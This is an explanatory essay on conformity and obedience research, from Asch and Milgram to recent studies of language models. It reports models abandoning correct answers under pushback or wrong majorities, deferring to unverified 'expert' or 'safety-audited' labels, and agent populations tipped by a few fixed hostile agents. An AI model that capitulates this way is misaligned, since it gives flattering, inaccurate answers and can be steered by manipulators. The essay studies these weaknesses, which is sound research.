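# What Research on Conformity and Moral Courage Suggests About AI Resistance to Social Pressure

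## The classic experiments and what pressure means for a language model

Social psychologists have long studied conformity, which means changing an answer or action to match a group's more closely, and obedience, which means doing what an authority orders, here mainly when the order conflicts with one's own values. The best-known experiments on these topics date from the 1950s and early 1960s. Solomon Asch put one person in a room with a group that gave plainly wrong answers, and Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order people to give a stranger electric shocks.

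Researchers now run versions of both experiments on language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models sometimes drop a correct answer because a user objects to it or because several other answers they are shown disagree with it. Psychologists have seventy years of evidence about when people do the same and when they refuse. How much of that evidence applies to language models depends on what the human experiments found, which is more mixed than most retellings suggest, and on what "pressure" can mean for a system that receives everything as text.

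### Asch's line experiments

By 1950 psychologists had often shown that people's stated opinions shift when they learn what experts or a majority think. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, was suspicious of how easily these experiments worked. He thought the subjects might not have changed their minds, and might only have given the answers they thought a good subject should give. In his own experiment he asked a question of plain fact, so that anyone who followed the group had to contradict what they saw.

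*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) describes the procedure in full. A group of seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and matched a vertical line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in seating order. All but one were working with Asch. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before his turn. On six of the 18 comparisons, the others answered correctly, which helped make the group credible. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, which missed the true length by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

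The pressure was mild in form. Asch told the majority to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or act surprised at what he said. The experimenter wrote down every answer without comment. The subject heard his peers say a series of numbers and then had to say his own in front of them.

Of 37 control subjects who judged the lines alone and wrote down their answers privately, 35 made no errors, and the error rate for the whole group was below 1 percent. The 123 subjects who faced the unanimous majority erred on 36.8 percent of the critical trials, a figure Asch gave in both the 1955 article and the 1956 monograph. The other cited figure, about 32 percent, comes from an earlier and smaller series. *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (Asch, 1951) reported that 68 percent of the critical answers in that series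 were correct.

Individuals differed widely. In the 1956 data, 29 of the 123 subjects (24 percent) never gave a wrong answer on a critical trial, and six gave one on all 12. The median was three errors. The error rate also depended on the lines, ranging from 17.1 percent on the first critical trial to 54.5 percent on the fourth. Background seemed to matter less than Asch had expected. He drew his subjects from three colleges, one of which made a point of teaching self-reliance, but found no statistically significant differences between them. This puzzled him, and he wondered whether the students from that college had the hardest time because the people contradicting them were often their friends. In later variations, subjects with a single truthful partner made about a quarter as many errors.

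Asch noted that most of the critical answers were independent, and concluded that the facts on the cards had been the strongest influence. Textbooks have mostly left out this half of the result. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, summarized psychologist Richard Griggs's survey of 20 introductory textbooks. Fourteen gave the share of answers that followed the majority, and one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75 percent of subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent defied the group at least once.

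*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) blames incentives for this kind of retelling. Dramatic and morally loaded findings win attention in journals and the press, and a finding that ordinary people are weak or biased is then easy to reuse in training programs and supervision. Lönnqvist accuses some other famous experimenters of staging their results, but the complaint about Asch is only of selective emphasis. Lönnqvist also found that in three textbooks, chapters on unflattering topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression took up roughly four times as many pages as those on helping and cooperation.

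The correction about emphasis is sound, and Asch's tables support it. The explanation is harder to check, since a page count can show an imbalance but not its cause. The correction can also go too far. People answering alone get more than 99 percent of the answers right, so getting nearly two thirds right under group pressure is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds.

### Why people go along

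Asch interviewed every subject afterward and reported in 1955 that those who had yielded a great deal gave quite different reasons. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Some went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some general defect in themselves and tried to hide it by blending in. All the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done it.

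Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* introduced the terms psychologists still use for two kinds of social influence. Informational influence is following others because one takes their answers "as evidence about reality." Normative influence is following others to meet their expectations, and so gain their approval or avoid rejection, whatever one believes.

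Both informational and normative influence were probably at work in Asch's classroom. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a subject with his eyes shut might safely bet his life on what a unanimous group told him about a simple fact. But Asch's subject had his eyes open, and he trusted them too. It is reasonable to give weight to several honest observers who agree. He was also sitting among acquaintances who might find him ridiculous. Deutsch and Gerard counted a person's expectations of himself as a normative influence as well, because living up to them brings self-respect and falling short brings anxiety or guilt. On their account, a subject can feel normative pressure to stand by his own judgment as well as to give it up.

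People can conform through public compliance, which is saying what the group says without believing it, or through private acceptance, which is coming to believe it. Normative influence tends to produce compliance and informational influence tends to produce acceptance, but the pairing is loose because someone who goes along to keep the peace may later come to believe the group is right. Anyone who hears only the spoken answer cannot tell which has happened. Asch found both in his interviews. Some subjects had decided that the group was right, while many others, according to Jarrett, said they had been certain all along that it was wrong.

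Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, doubts that either kind of influence explains the typical subject, who dissented nine times and agreed three times. Someone who feared ridicule or thought the group was right should have agreed more often. Hodges reads the mixture as a sort of tact, in which the subject makes his disagreement plain but sometimes agrees to show that he takes the others seriously. Hodges does not suppose that people plan this, which makes the idea hard to test. The subjects' reasons that Asch reported in 1955 do not settle the question either, because they come mainly from those who agreed most or least often.

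### Milgram's orders and moral courage

Unlike Asch's majority, which never told anyone to agree, Milgram's experimenter gave orders. Milgram published the baseline procedure in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). A volunteer who believed he was in a study of punishment and learning became the "teacher"; the "learner" was secretly working with the experimenter. *Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) describes how the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair, attached an electrode to his wrist and sat the teacher in another room before a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The learner received no real shocks, but the teacher got a 45-volt sample, which made the machine convincing. The teacher had to go up one switch for each wrong answer. When he hesitated, the experimenter used a series of four prods, which PsychWiki's *Milgram's Study of Obedience*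 lists in order. The first politely asked him to carry on, the second told him that the experiment required it, and the third called it absolutely essential. The last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of 40 subjects, 26 went all the way to 450 volts and 14 broke off. (*The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram's later article for general readers, put the number at 25 and added that a psychiatrist had predicted about one in a thousand.) Few of them obeyed calmly. The Open University's course text mentions nervous laughing fits during the sessions and sighs of relief at the end. Milgram later varied the setup, and obedience rose and fell with the details.

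The 14 who stopped come closer than Asch's dissenters to what psychologists call moral courage, which means standing up for a moral standard despite expecting bad consequences for oneself. Those consequences are the main difference between moral courage and ordinary helping. Someone who carries a neighbor's shopping loses a few minutes and can expect thanks, while someone who tells her manager that a report to a client is false can expect anger and perhaps a lost promotion, and the client may never know what she did. Moral courage also usually involves opposing a person or group that is doing something wrong and wants to continue.

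Asch's dissenters endured some embarrassment, but the length of a line is not a moral matter, so "independence" describes most of them better than "moral courage." A few of the subjects he interviewed are a borderline case because they were standing up for honesty. They had come to believe that the majority was right, but they still reported what they saw because they felt obligated to.

### How developers make a chat model

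A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers first train it to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, adjusting the numbers slightly after each prediction to make the words that came next more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant, and may continue a customer's complaint rather than reply to it.

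The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example conversations that show how they want an assistant to reply. In preference training, which comes later, the model produces two or more replies to the same message, and people say which they prefer. Usually the developers then train a separate scoring model to imitate those choices, and adjust the chat model to give high-scoring replies more often. They also reward models for solving problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, where pleasing a reader does not help.

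When somebody uses the finished model, those numbers normally stay fixed, but the context, which is the text the model works from, changes. The context includes instructions from the company running the service, the conversation so far (including the model's own answers), and any documents, search results or messages from other programs. Many models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the context too.

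### Pressure as text

For a model answering a prompt, pressure is text. A researcher can recreate Asch's majority by listing other people's answers above the question, and anyone can type Milgram's prods into a chat word for word. In the most common case, which doesn't closely resemble either experiment, a user reads an answer and replies that it is wrong. Pushback is a user's disagreement with a model's answer, with or without a reason. A model capitulates when it gives up a well-grounded answer under pressure that contains no new evidence. Capitulation to a user is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

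A language model could act much like a person under normative influence without fearing rejection or wanting approval. Its training text contains many examples of people conforming for fear of rejection, such as employees who defer to the boss and friends who drop a correct point to keep the peace. A model that predicts such text well must be able to reproduce the pattern. Preference training may strengthen this pattern. If the people who compare replies favor agreement even slightly more than they should, the scoring model will learn that preference, and the chat model will earn higher scores for agreeing.

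Informational influence carries over more directly. A user may well know something the model does not, and agreement among five independent sources is evidence for a model just as it is for a person. The difference between compliance and acceptance is harder to carry over. A psychologist can ask a subject privately afterward what he really thought. Asking a model in a fresh conversation is not equivalent, because that removes both the pressure and anything the model might have learned from it. The model's chain of thought can offer a hint, but the reasoning written there may not match the process that produced the answer.

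Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the model correctly says it was not. If the user replies "I'm quite sure it was," she has added no evidence, and the model should keep its answer, perhaps explaining the rule about century years. If she replies that she is reading a Russian diary, the model should change its answer, because Russia still used the Julian calendar and had a February 29 that year.

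Asch's design cannot separate these two kinds of reply. On his critical trials the majority was always wrong, so a subject who ignored everyone would have scored perfectly. A developer who trained a model only on tests of this kind might end up with a stubborn model. The better standard is selective updating, which means that a model should change its answer when it is given a good reason, such as new evidence or a flaw in its argument, and keep it otherwise.

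## How a wrong majority changes answers

If people follow a majority because they take its answer as evidence, they should follow it more when more people agree, when the question is hard and when they doubt their own answer. Psychologists have tested all three predictions, and computer scientists have begun to test them on language models.

### How many people it takes

Asch varied the size of the majority. One or two people had little effect, three had a large effect, and adding more made hardly any further difference. He thought people take agreement among three others as showing what anyone would see, so a fourth only confirms it.

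Latané's social impact theory, from 1981, holds that a group's influence depends on how many people are in it, how much status or expertise they have, and how close they are to the person they influence. Each additional person increases the group's influence, but by less than the one before. The formula for the effect of numbers alone is I = sNᵗ, where I is the influence, N is the number of people, s is a constant that depends on the situation, and t is less than 1. If t is 0.45, a value that researchers have used for conformity experiments, doubling the group raises its influence by about 37 percent.

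Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, compared these ideas using 125 experiments with Asch's line task. When subjects answered aloud and face to face, majorities of three to seven people had similar effects, much as Asch had said. Conformity rose so slowly with majority size that, on the fitted trend, ten more people would add only about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely subjects differ). It rose more steeply when subjects sat in separate booths and answered privately, which makes sense if people treat a larger majority as stronger evidence even when nobody can disapprove of them. But only ten experiments used that arrangement, and in four others, where people answered privately while sitting with the group, larger majorities had less effect. Bond suggests that subjects may grow suspicious when many people all deny the obvious. We cannot tell from these experiments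 which formula is right, because only Asch had used majorities of more than nine, and his reports are inconsistent about how large his groups were.

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people followed the wrong majority on 29 percent of the critical trials, though the figure ranged from zero to 60 percent between experiments. Those that copied Asch's 1956 procedure and lines exactly averaged 25 percent, so his own result of 37 percent was relatively high. Bond and Smith also found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and was higher in countries whose people put more weight on the group than on the individual. But the features they recorded explained less than a fifth of the variation among the American experiments.

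### Hard questions, payment and opinions

In the American experiments, people conformed more when the majority's line was closer to the right length, as one would expect if they used others' answers to make up for what they could not see clearly. In an experiment published in 1996, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman asked 90 people to identify or describe figures they had seen, after two others had given a wrong answer, and promised some of the 90 $20 for scoring among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly wanted to be right relied on themselves if they could see the answer and on the others if they could not.

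Other experiments with payment have had mixed results, and some were very small. Franzen and Mader ran a larger one at the University of Bern (*The power of social influence*, 2023), with 210 subjects, 202 of whom they included in the analysis. Each subject sat with five people working with the researchers and compared lines ten times. These five gave the wrong answer six times. Subjects who weren't paid for accuracy went along with the wrong answer 33 percent of the time, close to Asch's result, although the rate varied from 10 to 47 percent depending on the lines. Subjects who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer went along 25 percent of the time.

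The payment gave people a reason to report what they saw, so the eight-point drop suggests that some unpaid subjects had been giving answers they did not believe. The remaining 25 percent is harder to interpret, because some subjects may have trusted the group and others may have thought a franc was too little to justify standing out.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same people five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For each question, some subjects heard the whole group say yes and the rest heard it say no.

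| Question | Said yes after the group said yes | Said yes after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| More power for the federal government? | 27% | 3% |
| More power for trade unions? | 72% | 29% |
| More power for the employers' association? | 44% | 6% |
| More liberties for citizens? | 81% | 33% |
| More freedom for companies? | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between people pushed toward yes and people pushed toward no is 38 points. This is not directly comparable to the 33 percent result for lines, although Franzen and Mader remark on how close the two figures are. People make almost no mistakes about the lines when they are alone, so 33 percent is the effect of one group pushing one way. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so the 38 points combine the effects of two groups pushing in opposite directions. If both groups pushed equally hard, each moved opinion by about 19 points.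 That is still a lot for a few strangers who gave no reasons, though many subjects may never have thought much about the employers' association.

### Choosing a word after a group has chosen

The most informative experiment on current language models uses a missing-word task instead of line comparisons. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, chose this task because they wanted one as easy for a model as comparing lines is for a person. They tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026. They also asked the same question 100 times without the model remembering, which no psychologist can do with a person. Because a model may answer differently each time, this shows how strongly it leans toward each answer.

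In the first of the experiment's three steps, each model filled in the blank in ten sentences, completing every sentence 100 times. One sentence described hikers who had heard about the view from a summit. GPT-6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models, most often called the view "breathtaking" and sometimes "spectacular."

Next, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou had another model supply words that GPT-6 Sol had never used in those 100 trials. A near word ("astonishing") meant almost the same as GPT-6 Sol's favorite, a medium word ("impressive") shared part of its meaning, and a far word ("obstructed") meant something quite different. The words were generated separately for each model and sentence.

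Finally, each model answered multiple-choice questions that offered two of these words and two unsuitable fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone, then 100 times after reading that one other participant had chosen a word, and 100 times each with two, five and ten participants. The participants were invented, and all chose whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often alone.

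The conformity shift is the share of trials in which the model chose the group's word after seeing the group's answers, minus the share in which it chose that word when answering alone, or Δₙ = sₙ − s₀, where n is the number of participants. A model that picks a word 20 percent of the time alone and 65 percent of the time with the group has a shift of 45 points. The models almost never picked a filler, so nearly all of the shift came from picking the other word in the pair less often.

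The shift was largest when the group backed a word that the model had also used on its own, averaging 22 points with one participant and 49 points with ten. When the group backed a word that the model had never used, against the model's favorite, the shift with ten participants averaged 30 points for near words, 24 for medium words and zero for far words. Some of these averages come from different sets of sentences, because a model that almost always wrote the same word had no second word of its own to test. Within the same model and sentence, however, the shift was still 14 to 19 points larger for the model's own words than for near words. The difference between near and medium words was too small to be statistically reliable.

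Averages don't show how abruptly some answers changed. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" to describe a view. It chose "spectacular" in 9 of 100 trials after one participant had done so, and in 99 after two had. But it never called the view "astonishing," even after ten participants had. On two other questions, a model moved significantly away from the group. In one case, a model alone called a gallery "deserted" rather than "empty" in 43 percent of trials, but almost never did so after five participants had chosen "deserted."

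The far words had no effect, so the models were not simply repeating whatever word appeared most often in the prompt. "Obstructed" appeared just as often as "spectacular" would have. The group's choice seems to combine with the model's own judgment of which word fits. When the group made a clear mistake of this kind, these models were more independent than Asch's subjects.

The group may have had some influence despite the zero. If a group's agreement multiplied the odds of its word by ten, a word that the model picks 20 percent of the time alone would rise to about 71 percent, while a word that it picks once in 100,000 trials would rise to about once in 10,000. The second change would be too small to notice in 100 trials. A stronger push or a less obviously wrong word might have worked. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a model to a far answer through a series of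 small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

The large shifts also need careful interpretation, because the task has no single right answer. "Spectacular" is a good word for a view, so a model that switches to it has made no mistake. When two words fit about equally well, other people's preference is a reasonable way to choose between them. The shift therefore measures how easily a group can move a model, but cannot show whether the model was right to move. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou connect shifts to words the model had already used with informational influence, since the group may help it decide between answers it already finds plausible. They connect shifts to new words with normative influence, but this connection is weak, because a near word that a model did not write in 100 trials can be just as plausible, and the model may adopt it for the same reason.

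The average shift increased as the group grew from one participant to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten, which resembles the flat stretch in the human data. For GPT-6 Sol, the average shift fell. In a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest, two participants moved the model 64 points from "wanton" toward "indiscriminate," and ten moved it 29. Bond's idea about suspicion would fit this drop, since ten identical answers look more like a setup than two do, but the experiment didn't test it.

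The shift also varied by model, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash when ten participants backed one of the model's own words. Each model's figure comes from only two to eight questions, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

### Uncertainty in older models

Researchers need questions with correct answers to test whether a majority makes models give wrong ones. Most evidence from such tests comes from older and smaller models, so it is more useful for understanding what drives conformity than for estimating how much current models conform. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reported that larger models made more independent decisions, although every model tested conformed to some extent.

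Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that models were more likely to conform when they were less certain of their original answer. They tested small open models from 2024 and, for factual questions, kept only those that a model answered correctly alone. They then showed the model answers from up to nine invented participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. Models had assigned a higher initial probability to their answers on the questions where they never conformed. Across 57 school and university subjects, one model, Llama 3 8B, tended to conform more where its knowledge was weaker (a correlation of −0.78). Its accuracy barely changed when the participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, which shows that it was responding to their agreement and not simply to the presence of wrong answers.

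*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three tasks of increasing uncertainty: judging whether circles were similar, identifying brain tumors and making psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. Alone, it answered every question correctly. After five wrong answers from peers, its accuracy fell to 50 percent for circles, 40 percent for tumors and zero for the drawings.

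Each figure in this apparently steady progression comes from only ten trials, so the results for circles and tumors differ by a single answer. When some of the peers answered correctly, the order of those two tasks reversed, with 80 percent accuracy for circles and 100 percent for tumors. Accuracy on the drawings was still zero. That result is striking, but uncertainty may not explain it, because the tasks differ in many other ways and a model that scores 100 percent alone shows no outward sign of being unsure.

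*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates the effect of uncertainty from a general habit of agreeing when a user pushes back. Models sometimes gave in even when they had been completely certain, and they gave in more often as their uncertainty rose. Both tendencies were stronger when the user's suggestion was more plausible, which is consistent with the difference between near and far words.

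### Social impact theory in models that see

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked 12 open models that can process both images and text to match lines, colors or numbers of dots. Each question had two options, and the researchers used only pictures that a model got right every time when it answered alone. They then showed the model up to ten earlier answers, all wrong, and measured the probability that it would also give the wrong answer.

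All of the models conformed. In people, conformity levels off after three or four participants, but most models' error rates kept rising as the group grew, in some cases until the models were almost always wrong. A few of the larger models did level off. These are open models of modest size, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Their results differ considerably from those of the six newer models, but the tasks differ too much to say how much of the contrast is due to progress. As social impact theory predicts, the models' conformity also depended on who the other participants were supposed to be, and they conformed much less when a few of the answers were correct.

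Bellina and colleagues varied difficulty by making the wrong color more or less similar to the right one. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more as difficulty increased, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean that the two orders were identical). Higher confidence went with less conformity in some models and more in others, and it had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for difficulty.

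This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two groups measured confidence differently. Zhu's group used the probability that the model gave to its answer. Bellina and colleagues used the raw score for the correct answer, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. A model can also give the wrong answer a high score, so a high raw score for the correct answer does not by itself show confidence. Bellina's group had also discarded every picture on which a model showed any doubt, which left little uncertainty to study. Their result is a reason to distrust this measure of confidence, but it is weaker evidence that confidence itself does not matter, especially as difficulty may be a better sign of how close a model was to changing its answer.

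### What happens when every agent conforms

So far, the other participants' answers have been fixed. In a population of AI agents (models that act and exchange messages with one another), each agent's answer becomes part of the majority that the others see. Even if each agent has only a modest tendency to conform, those that do add to the majority, which can lead more agents to conform.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. A typical run used 50 copies of one model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent, told it what all the others currently supported and asked which side it took. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier steps.

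A single formula described almost all the models. Let m stand for the balance of opinion, from +1 when everyone supports opinion A to −1 when everyone supports B. The probability that an agent chooses A is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The number β is the strength of the pull toward the majority, and h is the model's own bias, which is positive if it favors A.

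With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent in an evenly divided population chooses A 69 percent of the time, and the group soon drifts toward A. If the same agents start with only 10 percent on A, each agent that reconsiders chooses A just 8 percent of the time. Because that is less than the current share, support for A shrinks further and settles at around 6 percent. If the bias is twice as strong (h = 0.4), an agent facing the same 90 percent majority chooses A 17 percent of the time, which is enough for A to gain ground and eventually win.

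The simulations behaved the same way. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, no matter how few of them supported it at first. When the choice was between classifying people by gender self-identification or by biological sex, the copies moved toward self-identification from an even split, but almost always settled on biological sex if about 90 percent of them started there. This model could get stuck in a position against its own bias on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with 30 percent for the version of ChatGPT that De Marzo and colleagues tested.

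They call such a trapped state "misaligned," meaning only that the group holds a position it would not have reached from an even split. The position need not be harmful or false. Their warning that a small number of hostile agents could tip a population depends on what counts as small. In their main example, they added 35 agents that never changed position to a population of 50. More worryingly, the population kept its new position after the 35 had gone, when nothing in the system would show that anyone had interfered.

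Something similar can happen even when agents do not see the whole population. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words. Each agent gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they do not, and remembers its last five rounds. To simulate very large populations, the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. They used four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

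Playing the game could strengthen or reverse a preference that the agents already had, or create one where they had none. Single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay," but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay." Outcomes were also more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents started with no preference between "White" and "African," but they settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs with three agents, 72 percent with ten, 98 percent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their recent history determines the result.

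The goal of this game is to match one's partners, so an agent that goes along with them is playing well. Neither word is correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether a population would abandon a true answer. It does show that testing one agent may reveal little about how a population will behave. Single agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his," yet Flint and colleagues found that populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his."

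## The effect of being observed, sharing a group and having an ally

The size of a majority and the difficulty of the question affect how much the majority's answer counts as evidence. People also respond to who is watching, who the others are and whether anyone agrees with them. An experimenter can change each of these last three while keeping the majority's answer the same, which makes it easier to tell whether people conform to fit in or to be right.

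### Public and private answers

Answering in private should weaken normative influence but not informational influence. In their 1955 experiment, Deutsch and Gerard had some subjects answer face to face and others answer anonymously by pressing buttons in separate booths. Those in the booths still followed the majority, but less often. Psychologists have also linked public conformity to people's expectations that others will judge what they do and that they will have to keep dealing with those others.

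*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these conditions on six language models. The prompt put the model in a meeting of 20 people who were voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It said that the model privately preferred one fruit and that a few colleagues all preferred the other. The ballot was secret in one version, while in the other everyone would see the model's name and vote. The researchers ran each version 120 times, swapping the fruits to cancel out any liking for apples or bananas, and counted how often the model voted with its colleagues. Since neither fruit is correct, they took the difference in this count between the two ballots as a measure of normative influence.

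GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models conformed more when the ballot was named, and the Llama model then voted with its colleagues every time. The named ballot alone did not affect GPT-5.1, the newest of the six models. But GPT-5.1 conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review, or when the colleagues were regular teammates rather than strangers it would never work with again. The review increased conformity in five models and the continuing relationship in four. (The larger Llama model could not conform any more than it already did.) The smaller Llama model did not respond to any of these changes, or to a statement that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall color and lighting, which increased conformity in the other five.

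The prompt did not state that the performance review would reward agreement, and a manager might equally value an employee who votes for her own preference. The models may only have been reproducing the office behavior in their training text, and this experiment cannot distinguish that from a wish for approval. The secret ballot may also have acted as a hint, because its purpose is to let people vote as they like.

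The results are also less precise than you would expect from 120 runs. Most of the models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so a small influence can move the count from almost none to almost all. The counts therefore show the direction of a sentence's effect on the vote, but not its strength. The vote was also about a piece of fruit, and going along with colleagues on that is ordinary courtesy. We would learn more by comparing a named and a secret vote on something where the colleagues were wrong and the mistake mattered.

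Bito and colleagues also examined the larger Llama model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. They recorded the activations just before the model voted, and subtracted those for the secret ballot from those for the named one. At each layer l this gives a direction, Δhₗ = hₗ(named) − hₗ(secret), which shows how the change of wording moved the model's internal state. They calculated a second direction from the prompts about well-informed and uninformed colleagues, then compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was below zero up to about layer 25 and rose quickly in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output.

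They suggest that normative and informational conformity may work differently inside the model. The comparison cannot show this, because it is between different prompts, not between runs in which the model conformed and runs in which it did not. A sentence about ballots will change the activations differently from a sentence about wall color, whatever the model does next. The evidence would be stronger if the sentences about names, reviews and teammates all moved the activations in the same direction, or if artificially adding that direction made the model conform without any such sentence.

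### Whose group the majority belongs to

In another of their tests, only one colleague expressed a preference, and the prompt included a record of earlier meetings. Four of the six models followed this colleague more often if the record showed others supporting him. Three followed a colleague more often if he merely wore the same color of shirt as someone others had supported. One model did the opposite, and two never followed him.

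In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed that people favor their own group even when the groups are based on something as trivial as a preference for one abstract painter over another. John Turner and colleagues later developed self-categorization theory, which explains why group membership should affect conformity. People expect members of their own group to see things as they do, so disagreement within the group gives them a reason to doubt themselves. They find disagreement from outsiders less surprising and easier to dismiss.

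Dominic Abrams and colleagues applied this idea to Asch's experiment in 1990. Their subjects publicly gave an obviously wrong answer 58 percent of the time when members of their own group had given it, and 8 percent of the time when members of another group had. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gives a rate of 32 percent for a neutral group. That is also the rate in Asch's 1951 series, so it may describe his subjects rather than Abrams's. The 50-point gap between the two groups does not depend on this figure.

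Soffer and her coauthors adapted the experiment for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn with rows of equals signs. Each model saw only questions it had answered correctly alone. It then read the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option without giving reasons. The model had to reply with a single letter. With no group labels, the models followed the majority 13.3 percent of the time. In the other conditions, the prompt included the model's own group and listed each participant's group beside the answer.

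| Groups | Followed a wrong majority from its own group | Followed a wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

People in the Abrams experiment were about seven times as likely to follow their own group as the other group, while these models were about twice as likely. The least informative labels had the largest effect. Being in Group Green is unrelated to whether a participant knows any physics, so the drop from 13.3 to 4.2 percent cannot be a reasonable response to weaker evidence. Soffer and colleagues think the models learned to favor their own group from text in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders, though they admit the label may work through some simpler association.

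The results show that labels change how much a model conforms. But the majority was always wrong, as in Asch's experiment, so the results don't show whether labels make a model better or worse at choosing when to conform.

The models did not reliably discount human majorities. This may be because training teaches models to take people seriously, or because models already assume that unlabeled participants in a study are human, so the "human" label added nothing. The second explanation is simpler, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer the first.

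In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether expertise matters more than being human. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds and told them that one, three, five or nine others had all given the same answer. The prompt described these others as friends, experts or other language models. The reported answer was right about half the time under each label.

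Nine experts who gave the wrong answer had much more influence on the tested models than nine language models that gave the same answer did. The tested models went along with the experts on 36.5 percent of the reading comprehension questions and with the language models on 16 percent. The figures were 39 and 15.5 percent for questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and 63.9 and 38.7 percent for moral judgments. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

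The models got some of these questions wrong even when answering alone. Bajaj and Tiganj kept those questions in, and they made up 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions and 13 to 38 percent of the moral ones, depending on the model. Allowing for them, nine language models had only a little influence on the reading questions, while nine experts had a lot. In a second experiment, one expert and one language model disagreed. The tested models seldom changed their answers, but 81 to 95 percent of the changes were toward the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were toward the language model.

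Following experts is usually sensible, but anyone can type the word "expert," and the models in this experiment had no way to check it. A safety credential also had an effect, although safety training is a poor reason to trust a system's answer to a physics question, even if it may be a good reason to trust the system with a password. When Soffer and colleagues labeled the wrong majority "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited," without saying whether the model had the same status, the model followed the majority 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for participants who lacked the credential.

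Reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of group labels. When Soffer and her coauthors let the models explain their reasoning first, conformity to an unlabeled majority fell to 6.7 percent. Conformity was 8.1 percent when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6 percent when it came from the other group, neither reliably different from the unlabeled case. Only the labels Blue and Green still had a small effect. The larger differences therefore matter most for systems that skip the reasoning to save money. Reasoning may not make a model more selective about when to conform, though. Soffer and her coauthors cite work by Qu and colleagues, also from 2026, in which reasoning made models less likely to accept a majority's answer when the majority was right.

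### Why an ally helps people

In the best-known variation of Asch's experiment, one other member of the group gave the correct answer. This ally reduced the error rate from about 32 percent to about 5.5 percent in the 1951 series. In 1955, Asch reported a smaller reduction, to a quarter of the rate without an ally. Psychologists disagree about why one person makes so much difference.

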